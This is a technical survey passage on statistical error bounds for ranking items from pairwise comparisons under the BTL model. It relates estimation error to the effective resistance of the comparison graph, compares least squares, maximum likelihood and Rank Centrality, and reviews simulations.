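The second term adds the reciprocals of roughly the largest 1% of the m smallest eigenvalues. With m = 2 it is 1/μ_2, whereas the upper bound has n/μ_2, so the two can differ by a factor of up to n. For the two groups, the lower bound is of order n³/N and the upper bound n⁴/N. The lower bound has the right order here because one reciprocal makes up nearly the whole sum. For a two-dimensional grid the bounds are n²/N and n³/N, and the paper leaves open whether a grid is among the best graphs, which matters for its design recommendations.

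A bound on the total error also only loosely limits the error in any single item's score, and one misplaced item can change the top of a ranking. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2022), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, therefore studied the largest error in any score under maximum likelihood. They assume only that the graph is connected, whereas earlier work on general graphs by Yan and co-authors required a dense graph.

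Shah and colleagues proved that when annotators state the difference between two items as a number with Gaussian noise, the worst-case total error is of order (1/k)·(1/λ2 + … + 1/λn). They conjectured that the same holds for ordinary comparisons. The sum of reciprocals equals (n − 1)·R_avg/2, so the conjecture means that the mean squared error per item is proportional to the average resistance divided by k. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower bounds and confirmed one direction of the conjecture, that no method can guarantee an error of a smaller order.

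## Proofs that the error scales with resistance

In 2019 Hendrickx and colleagues proved that, for large k, the relative error of a simple least-squares method is at most of the order of √(resistance/k), and that no method can do much better. A year later they looked for the exact rate, up to a constant factor.

### The least-squares method

For each compared pair, the log win ratio estimates the score difference u_i − u_j. If the comparison graph contains loops, these estimates usually contradict each other, so the method chooses the scores that minimize

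the sum over edges of [(û_i − û_j) − log(F_ij/F_ji)]²,

where F_ij is the fraction of their comparisons that i won. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one linear equation for each item. The fitted differences between the item and its neighbours must add up to the sum of its log win ratios. In matrix form this is Lû = s, where L is the graph Laplacian and s lists those sums. Known algorithms solve such a system in a time nearly proportional to the number of edges.

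In the triangle from the hand calculation, the sums are 0.61 for A, −0.49 for B and −0.12 for C. If the scores add up to zero, each left-hand side is three times that item's score, so the scores are 0.20, −0.16 and −0.04. The difference between A and B is 0.36, as before.

### From edges to pairs

The proof starts by approximating the logarithm by its tangent line. The error in a log win ratio is v_ij·(F_ij − p_ij), where p_ij is the true win probability, plus a remainder from the logarithm's curvature. Let C be a suitable multiple of log(n/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every F_ij is within √(C/(k·v_ij)) of p_ij, which makes every remainder at most on the order of v_ij·C/k. The remainder therefore shrinks like 1/k, faster than the main term, which shrinks like 1/√k.

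Since the scores solve a linear system, the error in û_i − û_j is a weighted sum of the edge errors. As in the hand calculation, the weights are the currents that flow when one ampere enters at i and leaves at j. Here each edge has a resistance of one ohm, because the method treats all edges alike. To write this as a formula, let B be the matrix with one column per edge that has 1 in the row of one end, −1 in the row of the other and zeros elsewhere. Then L = BBᵀ, the currents are f = BᵀL†(e_i − e_j), and their squared length is

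Σ f² = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L† L L† (e_i − e_j) = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L† (e_i − e_j) = R_ij.

The main terms of different edges are independent and have variance v/k, so they contribute at most (b + 1/b + 2)·R_ij/k to the variance of û_i − û_j. A high-probability theorem must also bound the chance of unusually large errors. For this, the proof uses only the fact that each outcome is 0 or 1, and doesn't use the predictability of lopsided comparisons. The resulting bound is b²·R_ij·(1 + log(1/δ))/k, so one of its two factors of b comes from the proof rather than the method.

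The remainders might not cancel, so the proof adds up their absolute values. Current flows only through edges on routes from i to j that repeat no item. If there are E_ij such edges, the absolute currents add up to at most √(R_ij·E_ij). The squared effect of the remainders is then at most of the order of b²·C²·R_ij·E_ij/k². This bound also contains the resistance, but it falls faster by a factor of k.

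### From pairs to the whole vector

Because the relative error allows any rescaling of the estimate, we can rescale it to be exact for a chosen reference item. The squared relative error is then at most the average over all items i, weighted by w_i², of the squared relative error in item i's quality ratio to the reference item.

A weighted average is at most as large as its largest term, which gives a bound with R_max. Alternatively, no weight is more than b²/n, and for a well-chosen reference item the average resistance to the other items is at most R_avg. This gives a bound with R_avg and another factor of b². The theorem combines the two:

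**squared relative error ≤ constant · (1 + log(1/δ)) · min(b²·R_max, b⁴·R_avg)/k,**

with probability at least 1 − δ, once k exceeds a threshold that depends on the graph and on b.

The part with R_avg is smaller only if b² is less than R_max/R_avg. That ratio is about 3 on a line but can be much larger. For example, suppose people compare all pairs among 90 answers, and ten more answers form a chain attached to one of the 90. R_max is then 10.0 ohms and R_avg is only 1.06, so the ratio is about 9.

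The published proof has one small gap. Its tail bound holds for one pair at a time, but the last step applies it to all pairs at once, which would normally add a factor of log n. Applying the tail bound directly to the weighted average avoids this factor.

### A lower bound for every method

Hendrickx and colleagues also proved that for large k, the worst-case expected squared relative error of any method is at least of the order of R_avg/k. Proofs of this kind use different sets of qualities that produce almost the same answers. If nobody can tell which set is true from the answers, every method must make a large error on at least one of them.

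The qualities can't all be exactly equal here. As Negahban and colleagues remark, when b = 1 a method can get zero error by ignoring the data and declaring a tie. The proof therefore starts from equal qualities and changes them slightly. Let x_m be the eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ_m, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to one. For each m from 2 to n, a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract ε·x_m/√λ_m.

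Reversing one sign changes the scores by about 2ε·x_m/√λ_m. The squares of the resulting changes in score differences, added up over all edges, come to

4ε² · x_mᵀLx_m/λ_m = 4ε².

Every sign is therefore equally hard to detect, whatever its eigenvalue. If ε² = 1/(16k), someone who knew all the other signs would still guess the remaining one wrong about 45% of the time.

The cost of not knowing a sign does depend on the eigenvalue. It adds about ε²/λ_m to the squared error in the qualities, which is large for slow patterns, such as a rise of one whole cluster relative to another. The squared length of the quality vector is about n, so the squared relative error is at least roughly

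(1/(16k)) · (1/n) · (1/λ2 + … + 1/λn) ≈ R_avg/(32k).

For nearly equal items, the hand calculation gives about 2R_avg/k for least squares. The two results differ by a factor of 64, but this factor is the same for every graph.

The Cramér–Rao bound would give the same rate more quickly, but it covers only unbiased estimates. *Ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Hendrickx, 2023) points out that many relevant estimates are biased.

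### The exact rate

The 2019 theorems leave two gaps between the upper and lower bounds. The upper bound contains b² or b⁴, while the lower bound contains no b, and R_max can be much larger than R_avg. With b = 10, the upper bound on the squared error is at least 100 times the lower bound, ignoring constants.

In 2020, Hendrickx and colleagues analysed weighted least squares, which divides each squared term by r + 1/r + 2, an estimate of v_ij where r is the observed win ratio. An even split of ten comparisons gives an estimate of 4, while a nine-to-one split gives 11.1, so the term for the uneven pair counts about a third as much.

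Their result for large k is

**expected squared relative error ≈ constant · Tr(L_γ†)/(k·‖w‖²),**

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and L_γ is the Laplacian in which edge (i, j) has weight 1/(w_i + w_j)². Weighted least squares achieves this rate, and the lower bound for any method has the same form. According to the paper, the constants do not depend on the graph or on b. The lower bound again uses random signs, but it starts from an arbitrary set of qualities instead of equal ones, so it applies near every w.

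The weights come from the change from scores to qualities. The score errors have covariance L_v†/k, where L_v has edge weights 1/v_ij = w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j)². A small error x_i in a score changes the quality by w_i·x_i. To describe errors in quality instead of errors in score, one therefore divides row i and column i of L_v by w_i. Call the result M. The entry of M for the edge between i and j is

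−(1/v_ij)/(w_i·w_j) = −1/(w_i + w_j)².

The best rescaling removes the part of the error that points along w. The remaining squared error has expected value Tr(M†)/(k·‖w‖²). Handling the scale was the difficult part of the proof. Requiring the estimated scores to add up to zero fixes the scale, but the upper and lower bounds then do not match. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore analysed a copy of the estimate rescaled by a factor that depends on the true qualities. This copy cannot be computed in practice, but it makes the same angle with w as the original estimate.

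For equal items, w_i = 1, every edge of L_γ has weight 1/4, and ‖w‖² = n. The formula becomes

4·Tr(L†)/(k·n) = (2(n − 1)/n) · R_avg/k,

which agrees with the hand calculation. In a star of 100 equal answers with k = 100, R_avg is 1.98 and the relative error is about 0.20.

For unequal items, however, the published formula needs a correction. M and L_γ have the same entries off the diagonal but different ones on it, so L_γ cannot replace M. The difference is small for answers of quality 3, 2 and 1 on a triangle, where the formula gives 0.73/k with L_γ and 0.75/k with M. It is much larger when people compare two answers of quality 10 only with a third answer, of quality 1. The hand calculation and M then both give a squared error of 6.05/k, while L_γ gives 0.80/k. If the third answer has quality 10 and the other two have quality 1, the correct value is 0.23/k, but L_γ gives 1.58/k. These discrepancies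 grow in proportion to b when b is large, so no fixed constant can account for them. The proof uses M, so replacing L_γ with M in the theorem corrects the mistake.

The corrected rate also has a form that is easier to interpret:

**expected squared relative error ≈ (1/k) · Σ q_i·q_j·R_ij, with q_i = w_i²/‖w‖²,**

where the sum runs over all pairs of items and each edge has a resistance of v_ij ohms. The error therefore depends on a weighted average of resistances, and pairs of good items count most. This closes both gaps, because the same expression describes what weighted least squares achieves and what no method can beat by more than a constant factor. Bounding the weights and the v_ij by powers of b gives at most 2b·R_max/k and at most 4b³·R_avg/k, each with one factor of b fewer than in 2019.

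In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues conjectured that the squared error is of order b·R_avg/k. This is too low if the best items are few and poorly connected. Suppose people compare all pairs among 1,000 items of quality 1, and compare each of ten items of quality 10 with only one of the 1,000. Most pairs have almost no resistance between them, so R_avg is 0.022 and the conjecture gives 0.22/k. The weighted average gives 5.8/k, because half of the weight is on the ten good items, each of which has only a single edge. Someone who wants to rank the best items accurately should therefore connect them well.

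Hendrickx describes similar results for other measures of error. For example, the optimal rate for the total squared error in the scores is Tr(L_v†)/k, which matches the conjecture of Shah and colleagues when k is large and b is fixed. The results also extend to cases where the number of comparisons differs between pairs, and to many other models in which the win probability depends on the difference between two scores.

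All these theorems assume that the comparison graph is fixed before anyone answers. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) uses the same kind of covariance formula for questionnaires that help a person choose between alternatives. It warns that the distribution of the estimates changes if earlier answers determine which pair comes next.

### Resistance and the spectral gap

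*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) describes the 2019 and 2020 papers as exceptions in a literature whose spectral-gap bounds mostly "fail to capture the correct error rates". The following table, based on one in the 2019 paper by Hendrickx and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bounds on the relative error are the second column multiplied by b^(5/2)/√k and the third multiplied by b/√k.

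| Comparison graph | Spectral-gap bound of Negahban and colleagues | Resistance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Line | n² | √n |
| Two-dimensional grid | n | 1 |
| Three-dimensional grid | n^(2/3) | 1 |
| Star | √n | 1 |
| Two stars joined at their centres | n^1.5 | 1 |
| Barbell | n^3.5 | √n |
| Random points in a square, joined to nearby points | n | 1 |
| Random graph | 1 | 1 |

The barbell consists of two groups of n/3 items, with all pairs compared within each group, joined by a line of the remaining n/3 items. The random graph has slightly more edges than it needs to be connected, and the two bounds agree on it because it has no bottleneck. Han and colleagues point out that in such well-connected graphs, the resistance between two items is closely related to their numbers of neighbours. On any connected graph, the resistance bound grows no faster than √n, because two items are at most n − 1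 edges apart, whereas the bound based on the spectral gap can grow like n^3.5.

Chandra, Raghavan and colleagues (1997), in *The Electrical Resistance of a Graph Captures Its Commute and Cover Times*, proved the inequality used earlier, 1/(n·λ2) ≤ R_max ≤ 2/λ2, while studying random walks. Both halves have short proofs. In terms of the eigenvectors x_m of L,

R_ij = Σ (x_m(i) − x_m(j))²/λ_m.

The numerators add up to 2 and no λ_m in the sum is smaller than λ2, so R_ij is at most 2/λ2. For the lower bound, the reciprocals of the eigenvalues add up to (n − 1)·R_avg/2, and one of them is 1/λ2, so R_avg is at least 2/((n − 1)·λ2). This is slightly stronger than the published bound.

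Neither bound can be tightened by more than a constant factor and still hold for all graphs. R_max is within a constant factor of the lower bound for a ring, and it equals the upper bound for a complete graph. Grids are far from both bounds. In a three-dimensional grid, the lower bound shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the upper bound grows like n^(2/3), while R_max stays below a constant. λ2 is therefore a poor guide to the resistance of such graphs.

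### Why a bottleneck ruins the spectral gap

A barbell of 99 items has 33 items in each group and 33 on the line. To cross from one group to the other, a random walker must reach the one item in its group that has an exit, choose the exit edge instead of the 32 edges back into the group, and get to the far end of the line before drifting back. Each requirement slows the crossing by a factor of order n, so the random-walk spectral gap is of order 1/n³. For 99 items, the inverse of the gap is about 18,000. The ratio of the largest to the smallest number of neighbours raises the bound from n³ to n^3.5.

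By contrast, an electric current between two items in different groups passes through the 34 edges of the line, which contribute 34 ohms. Within each group it spreads over many parallel routes, so the two groups together add only about 0.12 ohms.

Chandra and colleagues also proved a formula that links the two quantities. The expected number of steps for a random walk from i to j and back is

2 · (number of edges) · R_ij.

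In the barbell, this is about 74,000 steps for two items in different groups. The factor for the number of edges makes the walk a misleading guide to estimation error, because every additional comparison within a group provides information but also gives the walker another way to move around without leaving the group.

For example, adding 992 edges to a line of 99 items, with k comparisons on each new edge, turns the line into a barbell. The resistance between the ends falls from 98 to 34 ohms, and the average resistance falls from 33 to 17. If the items are equally good, the extra comparisons reduce the typical relative error by about 30%. But the expected time for a round trip between the ends rises from about 19,000 steps to 74,000, and the bound based on the spectral gap becomes about 19 times as large.

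### A loose bound is not a poor method

The table compares two bounds, not the accuracy of two methods. Hendrickx notes that Rank Centrality performs better than its bound suggests, and that it behaves approximately like weighted least squares with the weight

w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j)

on each edge. This follows from the balance of flows in the random walk, if one again replaces curves by tangents. The best weight is 1/v_ij = w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j)². For equal items, the two sets of weights differ only by a common factor, which has no effect on the estimate. Rank Centrality is then as accurate as weighted least squares when k is large, and its error follows the resistance on every graph, including the line and the barbell.

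When items differ in quality, Rank Centrality overweights an edge by a factor proportional to w_i + w_j. It counts a comparison between two items of quality 10 ten times as much as one between two items of quality 1, although both are equally informative. Kantorovich's inequality implies that if the largest of these factors is at most b times the smallest, the variance for any pair is at most (1 + b)²/(4b) times the best possible. With b = 10 this bound is 3.0, so the standard deviation is at most 1.7 times the best possible.

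In 2020, Hendrickx and colleagues conjectured that Rank Centrality achieves the optimal rate or comes very close, because their simulations showed little difference on ordinary graphs. For a fixed b and large k, the calculation above confirms this up to a factor that depends only on b. If b is very large, Rank Centrality can still do badly on a particular pair when most of the useful routes between the two items pass through low-quality items.

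The unweighted method of 2019 ignores the differences between the v_ij. With b = 10, the v_ij vary by a factor of about three, and by the same inequality, ignoring these differences raises the variance by at most 34%. The improvement from b² or b⁴ to the exact rate therefore comes almost entirely from a better proof. For large k, the error of maximum likelihood also scales with the resistance, even though the bound of Shah and colleagues contains 1/λ2.

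## Proofs for few comparisons per pair

The proofs that tie the error to the resistance assume a large k, but many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair. In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues required k to be at least a constant times

E_max · (log(n/δ))²,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and E_max is the largest value of E_ij, the number of edges on routes from i to j that repeat no item. E_max is 2 for a star, 99 for a line of 100 answers, and 4,950 if people compare all pairs of 100 answers. If the constant were 1 and δ were 0.05, the star would need about 120 comparisons per pair and the complete graph about 286,000.

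Extra edges thus raise the requirement even though they lower the resistance. This is a weakness of the proof, which treats the remainders from the tangent approximation as if they never cancelled. For the lower bound, k must be at least a constant times n · R_avg · √λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Hendrickx and colleagues proved their 2020 theorems "for large enough k" without stating a threshold.

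The least-squares method itself also fails at k = 1, where every log win ratio is infinite. The half-win convention would turn every result into a draw, so all items would tie no matter how people answered.

### Maximum likelihood with few comparisons

Maximum likelihood needs no win ratio for individual pairs. Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation per item:

number of wins of i = sum over all comparisons of i with some j of σ(û_i − û_j).

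The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict. If people compare an answer once with each of 50 others, its number of wins combines 50 noisy judgements. A tangent-line approximation can be accurate for that total even though it is useless for any single pair.

Yanxi Chen's *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* turns this idea into a theorem. Let b_E be the largest ratio of qualities between two items that people compare directly. Under a condition on the graph and on k, the error of the MLE in u_i − u_j is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

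√(b_E · log(n/δ) · R_ij/k)

plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/k. Here each edge has a resistance of v_ij ohms, so R_ij/k is the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance. The main term is therefore within a factor of √(b_E · log(n/δ)) of the best that an unbiased method could do.

b_E can be far smaller than the skewness b. If each of 100 items is twice as good as the one before it and people compare only neighbours, b_E is 2 but b is 2^99. Rank Centrality estimates qualities and then takes logarithms, so on such a ladder it must compute extremely small probabilities accurately. In Chen's tests on longer ladders of this kind, rounding errors spoiled the scores of the weakest items even with unlimited data.

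The condition concerns the curvature of the logistic function. When one ampere enters at i and leaves at j, each edge contributes the voltage across it, times k, times the square of the edge's own error bound. For every pair i and j that people compare directly, the sum of these contributions must be at most four times the main error bound. The sum shrinks like 1/k and the main bound like 1/√k, so a large enough k always satisfies the condition. On a line, a ring or a star, a k proportional to log(n/δ) is enough if b_E is fixed.

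For items that are far apart, the remainder can still exceed the main term. Suppose neighbours on a line differ by 1 in score, so that the better one wins 73% of the time. The log win ratio of a pair has a standard deviation of about 2.3/√k and overstates the difference by about 1.2/k on average. Random errors partly cancel along the line, but the biases add up. With 1,001 items and k = 100, the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard deviation of 7.1 and a bias of 11.7. Both are small compared with the true difference of 1,000, but the resistance predicts only the standard deviation. Chen points out that the bias dominates on such a line unless k is at least of order n.

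### Comparing only nearby items

Chen also studied graphs in which people can compare only items that are close together. Put n items in a line and let people compare each item k times with every other item at most r places away. For any two items, the error is then at most of the order of

b_E · √((n/r² + 1) · log(n/δ)/(r·k)).

Once r reaches √n, the bound for the two ends of the line is of the same order as the bound for neighbours. In the circuit, current leaving an item spreads over about r edges, which adds about 1/r ohms. To travel along the line, the current must cross about n/r blocks of r items each. About r² edges join adjacent blocks, so each crossing adds about 1/r² ohms and all the crossings together add about n/r³ ohms, which is less than 1/r if r is above √n.

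For 10,000 items and r = 100, people compare only 2% of all pairs. Two items 5,000 places apart have a resistance of about 0.025 ohms, compared with 0.010 for neighbours, so the error for the distant pair is only about 1.6 times as large. If the items form a two-dimensional grid instead, r only needs to be about √(log n), which is about 3 for 10,000 items and gives most items 24 neighbours.

However, on the line, the theorem applies only when r·k exceeds a constant times b_E⁵ · n · log(n/δ). In the example with r = 100, this means more than 1,200 comparisons per pair, even if the constant and b_E are both 1. Chen attributes this requirement to loose bounds in the proof and expects maximum likelihood to work with far fewer comparisons.

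For sparse data, the paper also proposes a method that splits the items into overlapping groups of neighbours, fits each group by maximum likelihood, and then shifts the groups' scores so that each shared item's scores agree as closely as possible. The main part of the method's error has the same order as in the formula above, even when each item is in only slightly more than log n comparisons. Over long distances, the biases can again add up, and the analysis does not bound them.

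### Separating noise from bias with one Newton step

In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved a bound that can hold with one comparison per pair and needs only λ2 to be large. Their theorem weights each edge by its number of comparisons, so with k comparisons per pair, R_ij is the one-ohm resistance divided by k and λ2 is k times the usual one. Suppose the skewness is bounded and λ2 grows faster than (log n)². For large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², the MLE is then finite and unique, and for all pairs at once

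**error in û_i − û_j ≤ constant · [√(R_ij · log n) + (log n)²/λ2],**

where the constant depends on b. A graph with many edges can have a large enough λ2 even when k = 1.

The two terms come from a single step of Newton's method, which approximates a curve by a parabola and jumps to the parabola's highest point. The step starts from the true scores, so it is possible only in a proof. The slope of the log-likelihood there depends only on the differences between actual and expected wins. The curvature is a graph Laplacian in which an edge with k comparisons has weight k/v_ij. The jump therefore moves the scores by

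(pseudoinverse of this Laplacian) × (actual wins − expected wins).

After the jump, the score difference between i and j is right on average, and its variance is the effective resistance between them when each edge has v_ij/k ohms. This is the formula from the hand calculation, but here it is exact for every k because it involves no log win ratios.

The MLE is at the peak of the real curve, some distance from the peak of the parabola. That distance depends on the squared edge errors, and each squared error is at most of the order of the edge's resistance times log n. To add up their effects, Han and colleagues look at the voltages that one ampere between i and j produces. The absolute values of these voltages, measured from their median, sum to at most 4(1 + log n)/λ2. One factor of log n therefore comes from the squared errors and the other from the voltages. Chen's proof follows an optimization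 method through many steps and needs the extra condition to control all of them. Han and colleagues don't need that condition because they have only the distance between the two peaks left to bound.

The table shows roughly how large k must be for each theorem to apply to 100 equally good answers. It assumes δ = 0.05 where a theorem uses it and sets every unspecified constant to 1. The true thresholds are probably much higher.

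| Comparison graph | Least squares, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019) | Maximum likelihood, Chen | Maximum likelihood, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5,700 | 8 | 21,000 |
| Ring | 5,800 | 8 | 5,400 |
| Star | 120 | 8 | 21 |
| Complete graph | 286,000 | below 1 | below 1 |

The newest theorem has the easiest condition to check, since it involves only λ2, but the theorem is weak on long, thin graphs. For the line of 10,000 items with r = 100, λ2 is about 0.03 per comparison, so the theorem applies only if k exceeds about 2,500. It therefore remains unknown whether maximum likelihood works on such graphs with very few comparisons.

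### A bias that more opponents do not remove

No proof could remove the second term in general, as Han and colleagues show with an example that GPT-6 helped them find. Item 1 has quality 2, item 2 has quality 1/2, and n − 2 opponents have quality 1. People compare each opponent k times with item 1 and k times with item 2, and make no other comparisons. The true score difference between items 1 and 2 is log 4, about 1.39, so item 1 would beat item 2 80% of the time. For large n and k, the error of the MLE is approximately

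û_1 − û_2 − log 4 ≈ 3/√((n − 2)k) · Z + 3/(4k),

where Z is a standard normal variable.

The variance of the noise equals the resistance of the circuit. Each edge has 4.5/k ohms, so a route through one opponent has 9/k ohms, and the n − 2 such routes in parallel have 9/(k(n − 2)) ohms. With n = 1,002 and k = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the bias is 0.075. Ten times as many opponents would reduce the noise to less than 0.01 but leave the bias at 0.075.

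The bias arises because each opponent takes part in only 20 comparisons, however many opponents there are, so the standard deviation of its estimated score is about 0.47. Item 1 takes part in 10,000 comparisons and wins very nearly two thirds of them, and the MLE must match item 1's average predicted win probability to that share. The logistic curve bends downwards above 50%, so scatter in the opponents' estimated scores lowers the average prediction, and û_1 must be too high by 3/(8k) to restore the match. By symmetry, û_2 is too low by the same amount.

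The formula is asymptotic in k, and the theorem requires k to grow faster than (log n)², which is 48 for n = 1,002. But the formula is still quite accurate at k = 10, where solving the likelihood equations for a very large number of opponents gives a bias of 0.079.

With k = 1, however, the true bias is much larger than the formula's 0.75. Opponents that beat both items or lose to both contribute nothing to the estimate, because their scores diverge. Of the rest, 80% lost to item 1 and beat item 2, and the fit places all of them halfway between the two items. To match that 80% win rate, item 1 must be log 4 above the halfway point, and therefore 2 log 4 above item 2. The estimated difference is twice the true one, and the predicted rate at which item 1 beats item 2 is 94% instead of 80%. Comparisons among the opponents would reduce the bias by making their scores more precise.

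In this example, bias and noise are about equal when k is π(n − 2)/32, or about 200 for 2,048 items. In simulations by Han and colleagues, the error fell as 1/k below that value of k and as 1/√k above it, as predicted.

### One comparison for each randomly chosen pair

Han and colleagues also apply their bound to random designs. Each pair enters the design independently, with its own probability, and people compare each chosen pair once. Let p_min be the smallest of these probabilities and d the smaller of the two items' expected numbers of opponents. If n·p_min grows faster than (log n)² and b is bounded, the error for every pair is at most of the order of

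√(log n/d) + (log n)²/(n·p_min),

with probability approaching one. A random graph needs about log n opponents per item just to be connected, so the requirement is only slightly more than a factor of log n above this minimum. Some pairs may be far more likely to enter the design than others. Earlier results of this kind mostly assumed that all pairs were equally likely or limited how much their probabilities could differ.

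If people compare each connected pair once in such a design and λ2 is large, the resistance between items with d_i and d_j opponents is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j. For two equally good answers with 50 opponents each, the resistance is about 0.04 ohms, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the estimated score difference. People would have to compare the two answers directly about 25 times to get the same precision.

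The guarantee for the worst pair takes effect slowly as the number of items grows. Han and colleagues simulated designs ranging from 2,048 items with an average of about 34 opponents each to 16,384 items with about 96 each. The largest error over all pairs fell only from 4.08 to 2.31, which still puts the odds off by a factor of ten. But the largest design has 134 million pairs, and 2.31 is the error for the worst of them. In a design with 8,192 items and about 68 opponents each, the mean absolute error among a set of 20 items was 0.34.

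None of these results applies to a dataset in which each answer appears in only one comparison, because λ2 is then zero.

### Confidence intervals for score differences

The Newton step also leads to a 95% confidence interval:

(û_i − û_j) ± 1.96 · √R̂_ij,

where each edge has v_ij/k ohms and the fitted scores supply the v_ij. In the triangle from the hand calculation, the interval around the estimate of 0.36 for A and B runs from 0.04 to 0.69, so A's chance of beating B is between 51% and 67%.

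Han and colleagues proved that the interval is valid for large n if λ2² · R_ij grows faster than (log n)⁴. Under this condition, the noise, √R_ij, is much larger than the possible bias, (log n)²/λ2. The pair must also be chosen in advance, so the theorem does not cover two items chosen because they ranked highest.

The condition is hardest to meet for pairs with a very low resistance, which are often the most heavily compared. In the example with 1,000 opponents and k = 10, the estimate is on average 0.075 too high, but the interval extends only 0.06 to either side of it, so it contains the true difference about 30% of the time. Han and colleagues saw the same effect in a random design with 8,192 items. When they raised the comparison probability for 20 items from 0.8% to 80%, the mean error among those items fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their intervals contained the truth much less than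 95% of the time. The intervals for the other items remained accurate.

On a real comparison graph, the intervals did better than the theorem suggests. Han and colleagues fitted scores to the results of 124,005 men's professional tennis matches among 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024. They then treated those scores as the truth and simulated new results for the same matches, so the test concerns the intervals, not whether tennis follows the BTL model. With the v_ij included in the edge weights, λ2 was only about 2, whereas (log n)² is 49. Even so, for nine pairs of players, four of which had never played each other, the intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. The part of the error that the Newton step leaves out averaged 2% to 10% of the noise.

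## Simulations of the error on different graphs

In a simulation, researchers choose the true qualities, generate the comparison outcomes by computer and measure how far the estimates are from the truth. They cannot measure this error directly for real chatbot answers, because nobody knows their true quality. Researchers can also try values of k far below those that the proofs require. But every simulation in this section draws its outcomes independently from the BTL model, so the results cannot show whether people's judgements follow that model, or how large the error becomes when annotators share a bias.

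### Least squares on random graphs and grids

In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues simulated their unweighted least-squares method. They drew new scores uniformly between 0 and log b for each run, so the results are averages over random qualities, not worst cases. For random graphs, they also drew a new graph for each run and discarded it if it was disconnected.

| Graph | What varied | k | b | Runs per point | Relative error |
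|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 items | k | varied | 10 | 100 | falls like 1/√k |
| Random | n, at a fixed average degree | 100 | 5 | 50 | levels off |
| Random | average degree, at a fixed n | 100 | 5 | 50 | falls like 1/√degree |
| Two-dimensional grid | n | 100 | several values | 1,000 | grows about like √(log n) |
| Three-dimensional grid | n | 100 | several values | 2,000 | levels off |

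The first row matters most for practice, because the error fell like 1/√k even at small k. A random graph with 100 items and ten neighbours per item has about 500 edges, so the 2019 theorem would require a k of about 29,000 even if its unspecified constant were 1. The half-win convention probably had little effect in these runs, because only about 5% of pairs are unanimous when k = 10 and b = 10.

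The results for random graphs also agree with the hand calculation. If items have d neighbours on average, the average resistance is about 2/d, and the relative error for equal items is about 2/√(dk), regardless of the number of items. For d = 10 and k = 100, this is 6%. The simulated errors are probably a little too low at low degrees, because graphs with an isolated item were discarded. At an average degree of 5, about 45% of random graphs with 100 items contain one.

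Simulations on grids can show whether the error follows the resistance or the spectral gap, but simulations on random graphs cannot, because the two bounds agree there. As the number of items rises from 100 to 10,000, √(log n) grows by 41%, while the spectral-gap bound grows 100-fold on a two-dimensional grid and 22-fold on a three-dimensional one. The simulated errors followed the resistance. However, the spectral-gap bound was proved for Rank Centrality, and these simulations used least squares, so they don't show whether Rank Centrality has the larger error.

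### Five methods on three graphs

Hendrickx and colleagues made that comparison in 2020. They simulated Rank Centrality, which estimates qualities from a random walk, and four kinds of least squares:

- unweighted least squares;
- weighted least squares, with weights from the observed win ratios;
- an iterative version that computes the weights from the estimated qualities, fits again and repeats;
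- a version that uses the true variances, which is impossible in practice but shows how much accuracy is lost by estimating them.

The graphs were a two-dimensional grid with 100 items, a three-dimensional grid with 125, and a random graph with 100 items and an average degree of 10. Qualities were random numbers between 1 and 20, k went up to 300, and each point was the average of 50 runs. Weighted least squares was usually the best method, but only by a few per cent. Hendrickx and colleagues saw the same pattern on every ordinary graph they tried.

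The tangent approximation predicts a gap of about this size because Rank Centrality overweights each edge in proportion to w_i + w_j. If the qualities are uniform between 1 and 20, the standard deviation of this sum is 37% of its mean. Averaging many equally precise routes with weights that vary this much would raise the variance by about 14% and the error by about 7%.

Rank Centrality did as well as least squares even on the three-dimensional grid, where the bound Negahban and colleagues proved for it is far worse than the resistance bound. This suggested to Hendrickx and colleagues that the gap between the bounds comes from the proof rather than the method. But the simulation used only one grid size, which is weak evidence about how the error grows with n.

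No simulation is necessary for a line or a star, because Rank Centrality, least squares and maximum likelihood give exactly the same estimates on any graph without loops, provided no compared pair is unanimous. Least squares and maximum likelihood can match the observed win ratio on every edge, because without loops these ratios cannot conflict. Rank Centrality matches them too. After crossing an edge, its random walk can return only by the same edge, so in the long run it crosses each edge equally often in both directions. On a line, the resistance bound therefore also holds for Rank Centrality, and the much larger spectral-gap bound must be loose.

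This also partly answers Chen's question, in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, about whether Rank Centrality could estimate all the qualities in a long sequence of steadily better items from a reasonable number of comparisons. If people compare only neighbouring items, Rank Centrality needs no more comparisons than maximum likelihood does, ignoring computer rounding errors.

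### A pair on which Rank Centrality does badly

Hendrickx and colleagues found a graph on which the methods differ. They began with a line of items whose qualities range from 1 to a large b. Two items of equal quality sit on the line with one other item between them. The researchers then added about 50 items of quality 1 and compared each with both items in the equal pair. The added items barely affect the relative error of the whole vector because their qualities are so low, but they add about 50 routes between the two equal items.

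In single runs with k up to about 14,000, Rank Centrality's error in the difference between the two items was about ten times that of weighted least squares.

The tangent approximation gives the qualities that would produce such a gap. Suppose the two equal items have quality 100. If the item between them also has quality 100, Rank Centrality's standard deviation for the pair is only 6% above the best possible. If the middle item has quality 10,000, the standard deviation is 4.8 times the best possible. Each of the two items then wins only about one comparison in a hundred against the middle item, so the route through it is very noisy. Rank Centrality still gives this route two thirds of the weight, whereas the best weight is 2%. For a tenfold gap, the middle item would need a quality of about 45,000.

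### What became of the 2020 conjectures

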